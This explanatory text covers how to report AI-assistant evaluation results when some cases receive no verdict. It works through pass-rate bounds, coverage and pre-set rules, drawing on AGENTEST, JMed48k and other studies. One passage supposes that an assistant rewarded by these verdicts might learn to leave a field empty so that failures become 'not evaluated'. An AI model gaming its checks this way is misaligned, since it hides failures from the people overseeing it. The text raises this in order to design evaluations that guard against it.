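*AGENTEST* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether customer-service agents break business rules. When a model judges what an agent wrote, it must support its verdict with quotations from the log. If the quotations aren't in the log, the assertion stays undecided, and only a breached assertion counts as a violation. This suits a search for bugs, because engineers don't have to investigate faults that rest on invented quotations.

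A rule with no bug report hasn't necessarily passed. With one underlying model, the tests exposed violations of 89 of 551 specific rules. The agents may have obeyed many of the other 462, but some assertions may have stayed undecided, and the system skips a rule if it can't set up the situation the rule describes.

Sometimes an answer cannot be marked because the test itself lacks something. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from Japan's licensing examinations for health professions. It excludes 93 questions that the ministry had withdrawn or for which it had published no usable answer, and scores models on the other 12,484. Counting the excluded questions against a model would be unfair, because there is no official answer to mark against. A blank answer to a valid question can reasonably be counted as wrong, because the examiner has everything needed to mark it.

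### Reporting 200 cases when 60 have no verdict

Suppose the shop tests 200 conversations for disclosure of the refund limit. Of these, 120 pass, 20 fail and 60 are not evaluated. The pass rate among evaluated cases is:

120 / (120 + 20) = 85.7 per cent

The rate over all 200 depends on the 60 unknown cases. If all of them would fail, it is 120/200, or 60 per cent. If all would pass, it is 180/200, or 90 per cent. In general, with *P* passes, *U* unevaluated cases and *N* cases in total:

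*P* / *N* ≤ pass rate over all cases ≤ (*P* + *U*) / *N*

The bounds are *U*/*N* apart, which is 30 percentage points here. They depend on the 140 verdicts being correct, and they apply only to these 200 conversations.

If *q* is the unknown pass rate among the 60, the overall rate is 0.60 + 0.30*q*. If the 60 are a random selection, *q* is probably close to 85.7 per cent, and so is the overall rate. But 85.7 per cent is misleading when the reason cases went unevaluated is related to their outcomes. For example, the judge may return no verdict on long, hedged replies, which may also be the most likely to hint at the limit. If only half of the 60 would pass, the overall rate is 75 per cent.

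The pass rate among evaluated cases can also make a new version look better than it is. Suppose the next version of the assistant gets 110 passes, 10 fails and 80 cases without a verdict. This rate rises to 91.7 per cent, although the assistant has fewer passes than before. Its pass rate across all 200 cases could be anywhere from 55 to 95 per cent, so the results don't show whether it improved.

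The choice of denominator matters just as much for real results. The system that Fliti and colleagues built matched the researchers' labels in 349 cases, which is 75.7 per cent of the 461 cases it decided, or 45.6 per cent of the 765 cases when incomplete ones are included. The published accuracy is the lower figure, and it leaves out another 90 cases from two websites on which the browser agent failed. If those counted as errors, as they would under the policy of Qin and colleagues, the accuracy would be 40.8 per cent.

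By contrast, the 93 questions that Xun and colleagues removed barely affect a model's score. A model that scores 90 per cent on the remaining questions would score between 89.3 and 90.1 per cent with the 93 included, whatever their right answers were.

If the shop has kept the raw evidence, reviewers can narrow the bounds later. Suppose they read a random 20 of the 60 conversations and find that 12 pass. The estimate for *q* is then 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 36 to 81 per cent. This puts the overall rate at about 78 per cent, with a plausible range of 71 to 84 per cent, which is less than half as wide as the original range.

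### Whether the verdict hides failures

Developers could use "not evaluated" to hide bad results. For example, a team whose assistant often reveals the refund limit could declare the difficult conversations unsuitable for evaluation and report the pass rate for the rest.

Failures can also go unreported unintentionally. The hand labels by Fliti and colleagues include 31 real failures. The system reported 12 as failures and 6 as warnings, marked 6 as incomplete and passed the other 7. An earlier version, which required less evidence, caught 72.7 per cent of the failures in its own test, compared with 38.7 per cent for the final version. But only 23.5 per cent of the failures it reported were real, compared with 41.4 per cent for the final version. The two tests covered different cases, so the comparison is rough, but the stricter evidence requirement probably made the system miss some failures.

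Removing the third verdict wouldn't have revealed the six failures marked incomplete, because the system would have had to guess. A "pass" would have hidden them more thoroughly, as it did the other seven, whereas an incomplete result stays on a list of things to check.

The shop can make abuse harder by reporting coverage, the share of applicable cases that received a pass or a fail, next to every pass rate. In the example, coverage is 140/200, or 70 per cent. A reader who sees "85.7 per cent of evaluated cases, coverage 70 per cent" can tell that 30 per cent of applicable cases were not evaluated and ask about them.

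It should also decide before the run which properties may go unevaluated and for what reasons. Qin and colleagues fix which checks apply in this way, and Quan and colleagues fix their assertions before they see what the agent does. The shop could use rules like these:

- If the assistant was supposed to supply the evidence and didn't, the check fails. An empty `cause` field is an example.
- If the evaluator crashed, the developer runs it again on the same record and reports how often this happened.
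- If the test never collected the evidence, the property is not evaluated, and the report names the missing evidence.

The first rule matters most if the verdicts also serve as rewards in training. An assistant that could turn a failure into "not evaluated" by leaving out a field might learn to leave it out.

### When a release needs a yes or no

A manager has to either release an assistant or withhold it, so it may seem simpler for the evaluator to return a yes or a no from the start.

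But the decision depends on more than the evidence, so the shop can apply different rules to the same report. It might refuse to release an assistant if even one refund check lacks a verdict, because a payment error costs money, but accept many missing verdicts about politeness. If the evaluator recorded every missing verdict as a fail, the politeness results would look bad, and engineers would spend time looking for faults that nobody had observed.

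Suppose the shop decides in advance to release only if at least 80 per cent of all 200 conversations are known to keep the refund limit confidential. The first report doesn't meet this standard, because its lower bound is 60 per cent, even though 85.7 per cent of the evaluated cases passed. Reviewers then read the 60 remaining conversations and find that 45 pass. The rate is now 165/200, or 82.5 per cent, which meets the standard, so the shop can release.

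If the evaluator had recorded the 60 conversations as fails, the reviewers could not have told them apart from the 20 real fails and would have had to reread all 80 to find the 45 that passed.
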